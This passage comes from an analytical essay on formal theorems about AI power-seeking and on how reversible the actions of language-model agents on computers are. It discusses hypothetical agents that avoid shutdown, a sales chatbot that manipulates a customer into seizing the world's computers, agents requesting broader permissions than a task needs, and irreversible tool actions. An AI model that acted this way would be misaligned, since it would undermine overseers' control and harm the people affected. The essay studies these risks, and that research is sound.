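|---|---|---|---|
| All actions and images | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 1/2 (and 1/2 for pixel 1) |
| All images | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | all but 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| The final state | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |

The pixels behave identically in all three rows. Ignoring actions creates the tendency because it merges histories only on the side where actions have no visible effect. Ignoring everything except the final state then weakens the tendency because it merges histories on the side where the agent is alive. More branching therefore strengthens the tendency only if the extra branches are on one side and the goals can depend on the differences between them.

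The argument also holds if flipping pixel 1 first only restricts the agent to two of the four pixels, instead of killing it. The agent would then still have 2⁴⁹ image histories ahead of it. The unrestricted agent's histories contain 2⁴⁹ separate copies of that set, so at most about one arrangement in 6 × 10¹⁴ would strictly favour the restriction.

Turner infers that an agent given a random goal over image histories might be far more dangerous than one given a random reward function over states. This may be true, but nobody sets an agent's goal by choosing a number for each of 10²⁹ histories.

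### Goals that depend on a few features

Designers usually reward a few things they can measure. Pac-Man, for example, gives points for eating dots. Most ways of shuffling those rewards among screens would give a large reward to one screen and none to a nearly identical one, and no one would write down such a goal. Turner has therefore also analyzed rewards that are weighted sums of features, where only the weights are swapped.

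In one of his small grids, an agent can go left to a region of two squares or right to a region of three, and can stay on any square. One left-hand square shows a triangle. On the right, one square shows a circle and another a star. The remaining squares are blank. If every square can have its own reward, the right side contains only one whole copy of the left, and the guarantee is one-half. Now let the reward depend only on the shape under the agent. There are three weights, and the agent strictly prefers the left only if the triangle has the highest. That happens in at most a third of the orders, so at least two-thirds favour going right or are indifferent. (The indifferent cases include those where all three weights are negative. The agent then looks for a blank square, and each side has one.)

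Counting features instead of squares strengthens the tendency here, but it can also weaken it. If staying alive gives access to a thousand times as many states as dying does, but the only features are "alive" and "dead", the guarantee falls from 1,000:1 to 1:1.

It can also remove the guarantee altogether. Suppose the features are the agent's two coordinates. Going left leads through (−1, 0) to a final square at (−1, −1), and going right leads through (1, 0) to a final square at (1, 1). The only available swap exchanges the weights on the two coordinates, which can't turn a negative coordinate into a positive one, even though the two sides look like mirror images. An agent with weights of −1 and −2 goes left both before and after the exchange, and an agent with two positive weights goes right both times. The theorem therefore gives no result, and what such agents tend to do depends on whether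 designers tend to choose positive weights.

The theorem carries over when the features fit the environment's symmetries, meaning that swapping the states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping those. The shapes meet this condition, but the signed coordinates don't.

Turner and Tadepalli meet the same problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*. After 1,000 steps, a player that has left the first room could be seeing any of vastly more screens than one that has stayed, so if each screen can have its own reward, nearly every arrangement of rewards favours leaving. They then consider a more realistic reward, which adds a fixed amount for each item the player is carrying, and a learning algorithm that can explore three more rooms. In the first room, the player can end up with nothing or with a key. If it explores, it can also get a sword,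 with or without the key. Their argument is now that swapping the values of the key and the sword would turn a player that stays into one that leaves, which guarantees only that at least half of the arrangements favour leaving. This understates how often a competent player would leave. If both items have positive value, a player that can fetch both will always leave, and this follows from what the goal rewards, without rearranging anything.

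### The objection from an unread log

In the pixel example, the tendency disappears when goals can depend on the agent's actions. Changing the environment while keeping the same kind of goal can have the same effect. If each image also displayed the agent's last choice, a dead agent's choices would produce different sequences of images, and the two sides would be equal again.

A commenter called Ofer used this to object to POWER itself. Turner (2021), in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, quotes the example of a student who describes every action in a blog that no one reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, so the state graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. If the tree is endless and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution,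 every state has the same POWER, because an identical tree lies ahead of each. If the tree ends after a fixed number of steps, POWER falls as the end approaches, but all states at a given step have the same POWER. In either case, no action leads to more POWER than any other, even though the blog doesn't change what the student can do in the world. A related objection is that if someone modelled a dead end as a million nearly identical states, most reward functions would favour it.

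Turner once accepted this criticism, but argues in the post that it is wrong. When engineers build an agent, they decide what information it receives and what outputs it can produce. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it does, these decisions and the way the world works fix the state graph, so a theorist can't choose which states count as separate. In Pac-Man, the claim that being caught by the red ghost is really "5 googolplex" different states is a factual claim about the agent's inputs, and it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal players would tend to die at once.

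Another reader replied that this only moves the choice to the design of the interface. A Pac-Man player could be given just three states: the start, the ghost and living happily ever after. Surviving would then offer no more options than dying. The reader thought practical pressures would rule out the extremes, since an agent with three states would play badly and an agent with a pointless log would be unwieldy. Turner answered that the interface needn't be unique. To predict what agents will do in an environment, one lists the interfaces that engineers might plausibly use, works out which goals they would probably assign with each, and then applies the theorems. He also thought it plausible, but didn't claim, that the choice of interface makes little practical difference.

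Turner is right that the graph isn't an arbitrary choice once the agent exists. But his procedure requires saying which goals engineers are likely to assign under each interface. The theorems were meant to make that step unnecessary, and anyone who has to take it can no longer rely on a count of all the arrangements.

His answer to the blog example shows why that step is needed. Most of the ordinary goals from the version without a blog favour avoiding shutdown. In the version with a blog, these goals still favour it by the same margin, because none of them depends on what the blog says. The even split appears only after adding an enormous number of new goals that do depend on it. Ofer objected that a log is a tiny part of the world and that its existence shouldn't affect what most goals favour, and suggested giving simpler goals more weight. Turner replied that plenty of simple goals also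 refer to the log. Ofer thought these were few compared with all the goals that refer to it. Neither offered a calculation, and the result would depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

Turner also made a point that applies directly to real computers. Ofer's log keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed, which a security camera wouldn't do. Once the agent is gone, its choices no longer affect the footage, so that branch of the tree shrinks to a single path and the usual argument for survival applies again.

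*The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* points out that extra detail makes no difference if it splits every state equally. If a better sensor splits every state in two, dying has 2 outcomes instead of 1, living has twice as many as before, and the ratio stays the same. A reader noted that this assumes equal detail everywhere. An agent that understands one part of the world closely and another only vaguely will have many states for the first and few for the second, so the first will dominate the count. Turner agreed and said he had only the start of a theory.

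### An agent that only produces text

Ofer and Turner also disagreed about a chatbot that works as a salesperson. Its state is all the text it and the customer have written so far. Ofer asked whether the state includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. If it does, the graph is an even tree and POWER is the same everywhere. Turner agreed but saw no problem, since most goals in such an environment don't favour any particular kind of message.

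Ofer worried that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that one has to derive instrumental convergence from the structure of the environment, and that it doesn't hold in every situation that involves a capable AI. In the pure text model, the agent fills one slot after another with text. Nothing can shut it down, and nothing that happens in the world changes what it can write.

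Ofer then proposed a richer model, in which the state records the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet, the agent's text appears there at each step without a physical cause, and the reward is the amount the customer pays. Some message might lead the customer to start a process that takes over most of the world's computers to secure the payments. If such a message exists, the best policy uses it or does at least as well by other means. Turner answered that the agent is still filling slots with text. As long as every sequence of messages leads to a different state, the tree is even, however complicated the world is.

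Both arguments are sound, but they answer different questions. Turner shows no tendency across all arrangements of rewards. Ofer considers one reward, money, which a company might well give a chatbot as a goal. An even tree can contain a path on which the agent seizes the world's computers, and that path can be the best one for a given goal even though it isn't best for most goals. So the absence of instrumental convergence in Turner's sense doesn't show that a particular agent is safe. The even tree also doesn't describe a chatbot that people actually use. As Turner says, if someone can switch the agent off for writing something strange, the graph is no longer regular and states differ in POWER again.

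### Counting sheep in Dreamland

In the Dreamland Problem, Thorstad uses the freedom to choose states to argue against the theorems, replacing shutdown with a closed network of harmless states. Suppose Dreamland has 1,000 states and the agent can stay in any of them. A patient agent then prefers Dreamland to the right-hand room of the eight-state example in 500 of every 501 arrangements of distinct rewards. The formal case for entering Dreamland is slightly stronger than the case for avoiding shutdown, because the fork result covers the choice between Dreamland and either room at every discount rate, whereas the shutdown argument in the original graph works only for a perfectly patient agent.

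In Thorstad's dilemma, defenders of the theorems must either accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which offers designers an easy fix, or concede that the dream states are too alike to count separately. Accepting the prediction hurts the defenders' case less than he suggests. The prediction is about goals in general, but developers select the goals of the agents they deploy. An agent that would rather count sheep than work is harmless but useless, and its developers would go on training it until it worked. The agents they kept would be the ones whose goals give Dreamland little value, so telling those agents about Dreamland wouldn't change their behaviour or make them safer. But if developers select goals, the original prediction about shutdown is weaker too. This defence therefore brings the defender close to Thorstad's separate complaint that rearranged values reveal little about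 the agent one actually has.

A defender of the power-seeking argument can concede that the dream states are alike and still compare numbers of outcomes, because the scaling result applies to features as well as to states, provided that the features fit the symmetries. If the agent's goals depend on features of the world and every dream state has the same features, Dreamland counts as one outcome, as shutdown does. The rooms count as more than one if their states differ in some feature.

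The defender can no longer read the numbers off a drawing. The two states in the right-hand room need the same scrutiny as the thousand in Dreamland, and may turn out to be just as alike. The defender has to show that an agent that stays on can bring about more differences *of the kind its goals depend on* than an agent that is off. This is very plausible for many goals. For example, an agent that is supposed to keep a website running can do more about it while it is on. But the evidence for this comes from knowledge of websites and the agent's task, and the theorem adds only a way to turn that knowledge into a fraction.

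### A computer that keeps logs

Suppose the four pixels are instead four settings on a computer, with no fatal first move and no 50-step limit. The agent changes one setting at each step. If the state consists of only the four settings, the agent can undo any change in one step and reach any combination in at most four. The bound for moves that can be undone then implies that all the states have nearly the same POWER for a patient agent.

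Suppose that the computer also writes every change to a log that the agent can't edit. The agent turns a setting on and then off again. The settings are as they were, but the log is two lines longer. If the log is part of the state, the agent is now in a new state and can't return to the old one. The same is true of everything else it does, so the agent can no longer undo any of its actions, even though it could undo all of them before the log was added and the settings still work exactly as they did.

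A clock has the same effect as a log, and so does the date on which a file was last modified. Ofer observed that a deterministic world contains an implicit log if one could in principle work out its whole past from its present state. Physicists call the laws of such a world reversible. In a world described in this much detail, an agent can't undo anything, because returning to an earlier state would require erasing the evidence of what it had done in between.

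The log doesn't make the agent more cautious about ordinary choices, even though it makes every fork one-way, as the POWER half of Proposition 6.9 requires. The same tree lies ahead whichever setting the agent changes, so each branch contains a copy of the other and neither has more POWER. Shutdown is different, because an ordinary log stops recording the agent's choices when the agent stops. Over 50 steps, an agent that stays on can produce an astronomical number of different logs, while one that shuts down at the start can produce only one (the second row of the table). If only the final settings count, the comparison is 8 outcomes against 1 (the third row). A realistic log therefore strengthens the formal tendency to avoid shutdown, whereas Ofer's log abolishes it. But the increase comes entirely from goals that depend on the order of lines in a log.

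It is hard to analyze a language-model agent without choosing how to describe its states. At each step, such an agent typically works from a transcript of its earlier tool calls and their results. Under Turner's rule that the agent's inputs determine its states, the transcript is the state, and it only gets longer. If the agent edits a file and then restores it, the transcript shows both edits. Under this rule, the agent can never return to an earlier state, even when the file is exactly as it was before.

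One can leave the log out of the state if none of the goals under consideration depend on it and nothing that happens later does either. Two states that differ only in their logs then have the same optimal value for each of those goals, so merging them does not change POWER averaged over those goals. With the log left out, restoring a file counts as returning to the earlier state, even though the computer as a whole is never in the same condition twice.

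Ofer's example meets the second condition because no one reads the blog, but people and programs do read the logs on real systems. Suppose that a security program suspends any account that renames more than 100 files in a day. An agent renames 100 files and restores their old names the next morning. Every file is then as it was, but one more rename that day would get the agent's account suspended. Until midnight, its renames are like tokens that it has used up, and the state has to include the count even if the agent's goal concerns only files. At midnight the count returns to zero, and renames can be undone again, after a delay.

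So "this environment is reversible" is incomplete unless you say what has to be restored. The computer in this example is reversible with respect to file names, reversible within a day with respect to the agent's permissions, and irreversible with respect to its log. Which description is appropriate depends on what the agent's goals are about and on who acts on the records. Both are facts about a particular deployment, and you can't learn them from the list of commands the agent can run.

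## Can the options in a real decision be ranked by how much power they give?

Even after an engineer has decided what counts as a separate state, the power-seeking theorems compare two options only when one contains a relabelled copy of the other. Toy graphs meet this condition easily because people design them to. In the eight-state example, every move has only one possible result, and the right-hand room is a copy of the left-hand room with one more arrow.

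Turner and colleagues call the symmetries that their fork result needs "hard-to-satisfy". They expect Theorem 6.13, which concerns where patient agents settle, to cover many of the regular environments that researchers build, because it doesn't depend on the route an agent takes. But irregular chance events, such as the random movement of ghosts in Pac-Man, can break the symmetry even there. If one door always leads to a room and another leads to an identical room 99 times in 100, the two options aren't exactly symmetric, because renaming states can't change a probability of 1 to 0.99. Turner and colleagues leave such "almost similar" sets to future work.

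### Two options that don't contain each other

Suppose a software agent maintains a program. It can keep the current version or upgrade to either of two new ones. Each upgrade has a 90 per cent chance of working and a 5 per cent chance of each of two failures, which are the same for both upgrades. All five outcomes are permanent, and the agent is patient enough to care only about which one it reaches.

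Neither option contains a copy of the other, because keeping the current version leads to a single guaranteed outcome, while upgrading offers a choice between two gambles.

There are five possible goals that assign a value of 1 to one ending and 0 to the other four. If the ending valued at 1 is keeping the current version, the agent keeps it. Otherwise the agent upgrades, since even a 5 per cent chance of reaching that ending is better than none. The agent therefore upgrades under four of the five goals.

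Suppose instead that a goal has a single disaster, worth −1, and four endings worth 0. If the disaster is the current version, the agent upgrades. If it is either of the failures, the agent keeps the current version. If it is one of the new versions, the agent is indifferent, because it can upgrade and safely choose the other. Keeping the current version is therefore better in two of the five cases, and upgrading is better in one. A claim about "most" reward functions has to hold in every family of rearranged goals, so neither option is favored by most reward functions.

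Making the upgrades safer doesn't change these counts. With a failure rate of one in a million, goals with a single disaster still favour keeping the current version by two to one, although the choice now makes almost no difference. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, 65 per cent of goals favour upgrading at the original failure rate, compared with 67 per cent if upgrades never fail. For this distribution of goals, a near-copy therefore gives nearly the same prediction as a copy, but it gives no prediction that holds for every distribution. A theorem about "almost similar" sets would have to restrict the goals it covers or ignore preferences too weak to matter.

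### Four ways to have more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how far one can rank options without knowing the agent's goal. He models decisions as a finite tree in which either the agent or chance picks the branch at each point, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. There are no rewards along the way and no discount rate. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each of its choices, possibly at random, and so fixes the probability of every outcome. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. A position in the tree is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery it can get from there.

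The agent's utility function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. Tarsney draws this function at random, under three conditions. First, swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely an assignment is. Second, every region of possible utility functions must have nonzero probability. Third, the agent must almost surely not be indifferent between all the outcomes.

He calls a ranking of positions weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher of two ranked positions as the lower. The ranking is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher position, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. These claims have to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney then proves results for four meanings of "more power":

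| Lotteries available from the more powerful position | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| All of the other position's lotteries, and more | Is more likely to choose it |
| All of the other's, with room to spare in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of the other's, and more | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| A relabelled copy of the other's, with room to spare in every direction | Is more likely to choose it |

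Survival usually falls under the first or second row. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and with some idealisation, a surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money or computing power may expand the set of available lotteries in every direction if it helps whatever the goal.

The third row is closest to the copy condition and gives the weakest result. In Tarsney's example, one branch leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other branch offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first branch's lottery into one of the second's, and the second branch also offers another lottery. But an agent takes the second branch only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which happens half the time. The extra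 lottery doesn't change this, because it benefits only agents that would have taken the second branch without it.

Tarsney concedes that real choices will rarely, if ever, fit the first two rows, because most actions close off something that another action leaves open.

### Why no ranking covers every pair

Tarsney proves that even a better definition of power couldn't rank all options. With three outcomes, he compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

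Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome, m to the middle one and 0 to the worst. Its expected utility is (1 + m)/2 if it rules out the worst outcome and 3/5 + m/5 if it makes the best one more likely. The first is larger when m is above 1/3, so an agent that finds most outcomes acceptable prefers to rule out the worst, while one that is hard to please prefers a better chance of the best.

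Rearranging the utilities doesn't change which position is better, because each position treats all the outcomes alike. Striking out is better under all six arrangements of 1, 0.9 and 0, and boosting is better under all six arrangements of 1, 0.1 and 0. Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution to put nearly all its probability close to either set of six. So whichever position a ranking places higher, there is a permitted distribution under which almost every agent chooses the other. No ranking that covers every pair of positions can therefore be even weakly convergent.

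Tarsney concludes that any measure of power derived from first principles will either leave some pairs of options unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. POWER gives every state a number once someone supplies a distribution of rewards, but it can fail to predict choices. In this decision, averaging the same way over independent uniform utilities gives 0.625 for striking out and 0.600 for boosting. Striking out ranks higher, but a population of hard-to-please agents would still choose boosting.

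A single number for power can still be useful under an added assumption about rewards. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measure how much an agent's current action reveals about its state a random number of steps later. They start from an earlier result that this quantity sets a lower bound on average reward if rewards are uniformly distributed across states. In a text version of a grid puzzle, an agent enclosed by fixed obstacles scored very low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored highest. Across text games, web tasks and tool-use tasks, the measure correlated strongly with average task performance.

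This is good evidence that a single number can summarise how well agents do over a spread of ordinary tasks. It doesn't conflict with Tarsney's theorem, because the assumption about rewards is the kind of information the theorem leaves out. The measure also depends on what agents actually do, so a position can score low because the agent overlooks most of its options there.

### When nearly every outcome is within reach

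Tarsney thinks we can predict an agent's behavior more confidently if it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Setting aside the drawbacks of pursuing it, absolute power is worth at least as much as any other position to every agent in his model. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the lotteries available to an agent changes the value of its position only slightly. He expects convergence to be much less useful for predicting what agents do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't get close to absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

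Whether a bid for power is worth making depends on what the agent already has. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, ordinary work is worth u, and a failed bid is worth f. A bid that gives absolute power with probability p is worthwhile when

p > (u − f)/(1 − f).

An agent that reconciles invoices might expect a value of 0.95 from doing its job, and a successful bid for more power might be worth 1. If a failed bid is worth 0, the agent needs a better than 95 per cent chance of success, because the job already achieves nearly all of its goal. If a failed bid is worth 0.9, the agent needs only a better than 50 per cent chance. At work, the bids that lose little when they fail are likely to be small ones, such as requesting broader permissions than the task needs when a refusal would delay the agent by only a few seconds.

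Whether an option gives near-absolute power also depends on which outcomes the agent's goal distinguishes. An agent with administrator rights on a test server can put that server into almost any configuration. If its goal concerns only the configuration, those rights are close to absolute power, and Tarsney's prediction is firm. If the goal is for a customer to pay an invoice, no permission on the server can guarantee success. The near-absolute condition therefore fits some narrow technical choices about access, but not most work that depends on other people's decisions. Control of a test server is also very far from the control over humanity that worries people about AI.

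Thorstad objects that an agent can find power useful without being willing to take it. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Tarsney accepts that an agent might be averse to seeking power, in which case no ranking would be absolutely convergent, but argues that someone who knows nothing about the agent's preferences has no reason to think aversion more likely than attraction. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

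That reply depends on our really not knowing the agent's goals. Thorstad doesn't think it is luck that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he expects a capable agent with reasonable training to be similar. Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents will have random goals, so the two disagree more about how much an outsider can know about a trained agent than about the mathematics.

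### A detour that most goals avoid

Tarsney's model leaves out the disadvantage of delay, which can reverse a prediction. In an appendix example from Turner and colleagues, the move that leads to more POWER is a detour for most reward functions. The same example can be described as a small building. From the start, an agent can go to an annex or straight to a hall. In the annex, it can stay or continue to the hall. In the hall, it can stay or go on to a back room, but it can't return to the annex.

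With uniform rewards and a perfectly patient agent, the annex has POWER 3/4, because the agent can still settle in the best of three places. The hall has POWER 2/3, because the agent can then choose between only two places. But the annex is the best place to settle for only one goal in three, and for all other goals, stopping there first wastes a step.

When the annex is best, an agent that goes there gains an average of a quarter of a unit of reward per step, forever. When it isn't, the detour loses an average of 3/8 of a unit once. POWER is an average over goals, so the large gains for the minority of goals that favor the annex outweigh the small losses for the rest. The chance that a move is optimal works more like a median, as Turner and colleagues point out, because each goal counts once however much it gains or loses. An engineer who has to place an agent before knowing its task should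 therefore choose the annex, even though an agent that knows its goal will usually go straight to the hall.

Tarsney's framework gives the opposite prediction for the same building. It does not penalize extra steps, and the annex offers every lottery the hall does and more. A third of random agents strictly prefer the annex. The rest are indifferent and choose by a coin toss, so two-thirds of all agents go to the annex. Penalizing a single step of delay reduces that share to a third. Such near-ties matter for a language-model agent because acquiring an option it may never use often takes at least one tool call. The result in the second row of the table is less fragile, since an agent that gains room in every direction will accept any sufficiently small penalty to get it.

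### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from random goals but finds much less support for power-seeking. He argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue it. For example, being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

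Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, that assigns a number to every complete way the world could go, according to how much it wants that outcome. The numbers are random and independent, with the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. In Gallow's main analysis, the description of a world includes what Sia does, so different actions never lead to the same world. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either action in any one-off choice between two actions with different expected consequences.

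When there are three or more actions and the values of the worlds all come from the same normal distribution, Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several worlds, and an average is seldom extreme enough to be the highest value. Gallow measures how concentrated an action's probabilities are by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This is 1 for a certain result and 1/2 for an even spread over four worlds.

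When the options are two actions with certain outcomes and one such four-way gamble, Sia chooses the gamble 28 per cent of the time and each of the other two 36 per cent. In Gallow's illustration, the chances for three actions are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. An action's chance of being chosen from n actions is never below 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, however uncertain its outcome, so with three actions it is at least 25 per cent.

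The other biases appear when Sia makes several choices in a row. Suppose that each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for another. If there are five prizes and her desires for them come from the same distribution, the first is best a fifth of the time, so she waits four times in five. By the same reasoning, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. If changing them would make her take prize a, and keeping them would let her take a or b, then changing leads to one possible world and keeping gives her a choice of two. She therefore keeps her desires in two cases out of three.

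Gallow agrees that random goals favour keeping options open, but denies that this amounts to seeking power or even survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option, and many start with roulette. If Sia commits to a plan at the start, she is therefore much more likely to play roulette, other things being equal.

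The example shows that an option can offer more choices but worse odds of survival, though this depends on the safe option ending the game. If Sia could stay safe and still act the next day, many plans would begin with the safe option too. With a limited number of rounds, none of Tarsney's four relations ranks the safe option against roulette, because the safe option gives a certain result, which no roulette plan does, and roulette gives a choice of plans.

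Gallow similarly argues that eliminating people might protect Sia from interference but might also leave her with fewer decisions, since other agents create decisions for her. He also warns against treating "more likely" as "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't at all likely to say either.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid Gallow's questions about random goals by treating human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but it concedes that knowing the direction of an effect without its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction". Tarsney answers another of Gallow's objections, that the value of power is trivial if power just means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost. His results also bear on costs, since they show that an agent will accept some risk to gain room to move in every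 direction.

### Comparing plans or comparing first steps

A commenter on the online draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* raised a stronger objection. Gallow's fifty-fifty result compares one complete plan with another. But even if each plan in any pair were equally likely to be the better one, nearly all of the best plans could begin by improving technology. The commenter imagined an agent that adjusts a list of 1,000 numbers over a million steps. Each edit changes one number by 0.01, or by 0.1 if the agent has spent its first step on technology.

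Gallow replied that he didn't know which of two opposing biases would be stronger. More plans might begin with technology, which favours it, but those plans might be less predictable, which counts against it. The commenter then removed both biases by making every result certain and keeping the number of available actions the same.

The commenter is right about what the question should be, but the revised example doesn't settle it. Suppose there are ten possible first actions, including improving technology, each followed by equally many histories, and Sia's desire for each history is an independent draw from one distribution. The history Sia most desires is equally likely to begin with any of the ten actions, so improving technology has only a one-in-ten chance of being the best first step. Larger edits don't raise that chance, because they change which histories follow without increasing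 their number.

The answer changes if Sia values similar states similarly, because small edits then lead only to states she values almost equally, while larger edits can reach states she values much more. Several readers of *Instrumental Convergence?* criticised the independence assumption for ruling this out. They have a good case, since an agent that likes a tidy folder will probably like the same folder with one file renamed. Gallow asked his critics which distribution they would use instead. One reader answered that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that actual training produces, and that it is far from obvious that this distribution is dangerous in the way that arguments from instrumental convergence assume. That answer counts equally against the biases Gallow found, since he derived them from random desires too.

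## Which actions on a computer can be undone, and how often do agents take the others?

People can check which of a trained agent's actions can be undone, even if they disagree about what the agent wants. Many of the irreversible actions on a computer are familiar, and in 2026 researchers began to classify them and count how often agents take them.

### A computer drawn as a state graph

The state of a computer includes its files, running programs, database rows, access permissions, and the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that let a user act on other machines. The description can omit logs as long as nobody acts on them. Every tool call that changes any of these is a transition from one state to another.

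Many actions on a computer can be undone only because a copy exists. An agent that rewrites a paragraph can restore the old one if the text survives somewhere the agent can read, such as a backup or its own transcript. Git, the most widely used version-control program, stores a snapshot of a project each time someone commits a change, so edits to committed files can be undone. A snapshot of a whole disk can restore everything on the disk, but not what programs were holding in memory.

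Actions that can be undone can make a later action irreversible. If a file exists in three places, an agent can delete one copy and still restore it from the others. If it then deletes a second copy, it can restore both from the third. Deleting the third copy as well is irreversible, although the agent uses the same command each time.

A program can group several database changes into a transaction and cancel them all before committing them. After that, it needs a record of the old values to restore them.

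Whether a change to access rights can be undone sometimes depends on who tries to undo it, a complication that the small models leave out. An agent with administrator rights can grant and withdraw other users' permissions as often as it likes. If it withdraws its own administrator rights, it can't restore them, though another administrator could do so in a minute. Power-seeking arguments are about steps like this one, because the agent loses everything those rights gave it access to.

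Backups can't undo disclosure. If an agent posts a confidential file online, the file itself is unchanged, so there is nothing to restore. The agent can replace a leaked password, but people will still know what they read while the old one worked.

### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) turns these distinctions into five classes and applies them to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer tools to language models. A tool's class describes the result of a call that succeeds as requested, so it doesn't account for malfunctions.

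| Class | What recovery takes | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts back the exact earlier state | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable substitute at a limited, known cost | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 | 7.3% |
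| R4, irreversible | No recovery, as after disclosure or the loss of the only copy | 115 | 21.5% |

They suggest letting an agent make R0 calls freely and R1 calls if it reports them afterwards. It should ask before R2 calls, unless someone has approved a budget for them, and before all R3 calls. It should never make R4 calls on its own authority.

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if three conditions hold. It must have access to a complete record of that state. It must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And nobody outside the system can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet only the first condition.

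The requirements about records and authority match the definition of an action that can be undone, but the requirement about outsiders goes further. If an agent puts a wrong price on a shop's website and corrects it an hour later, the page is the same as before, but some customers have seen the wrong price and may have ordered. An MDP can represent this only if the state includes what the customers know.

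Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57 per cent are in R4 and only 15 per cent in R1. This count makes computers look much less reversible than their undo buttons suggest, partly because the classification is deliberately cautious. A tool gets the class of its broadest effect, so a file editor that can also preview an edit gets the class for editing unless a separate rule covers previews. Anything unrecognised goes into R4. Operators can make some irreversible actions reversible by arranging to save the old state before each call. The call then counts as R1 as long as the program confirms that the copy exists, but the scheme never allows this for disclosure.

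The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. One of the two reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 (50.7 per cent) kept their draft class, 67 moved to a more severe class and 6 to a milder one. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole registry. Weighting the classes by their actual size raises the share that kept their draft class to about 74 per cent.

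The reviewer disagreed most with the draft labels on "restorable" tools, the class that matters most for reversibility. Of the 31 tools with that label, the reviewer kept only one as restorable and moved fifteen to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. If the reviewer's ratings are applied to the registry in proportion, roughly 52 per cent of tools have no effect, 31 per cent are irreversible and less than 1 per cent are exactly restorable. These figures rest on one reviewer and some very small groups, and independent raters might well disagree with both sets of labels.

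Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who is allowed to carry out the recovery. Nobody can determine either from a tool's name. MCP's own labels, such as read-only and destructive, are no substitute. They cannot mark an action as compensable, and when translated into the five classes, they differ from the draft labels for 118 of 481 comparable tools.

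### What happens when someone tries to undo an action

Waghmare and Sufi also carried out actions and tried to reverse them. In the file experiment, an agent edits a text file, a colleague may then edit it too, and someone undoes the agent's edit. They used four versions of the text and three ways of undoing the edit.

If nobody else had touched the file, all three ways of undoing the agent's edit restored it exactly. If a colleague had changed a different paragraph, putting back the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions. A rule that restores the copy only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit left the file unchanged. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. If both had edited the same line, the merge also left the file unchanged, for a person to sort out.

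Putting back the saved copy was a complete success by the definition used for MDPs, because it returned the file to its earlier state. That definition works when the agent is alone. When a colleague is working on the same file, people want a version that keeps the colleague's change and removes the agent's, and the file has never been in that state.

The same thing happened in SQLite, a small database program. The agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the agent deleted the table. The colleague's row was lost, but a test comparing the database before and after would have passed, because the database was exactly as it had been before the agent acted. Deleting a table with automatic numbering did not restore the database exactly, because it left behind a harmless, empty internal table. A tool for changing rows committed its changes immediately, so the usual command for cancelling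 a transaction could not undo them. Restoring a row worked only when the experimenters had saved its old value first.

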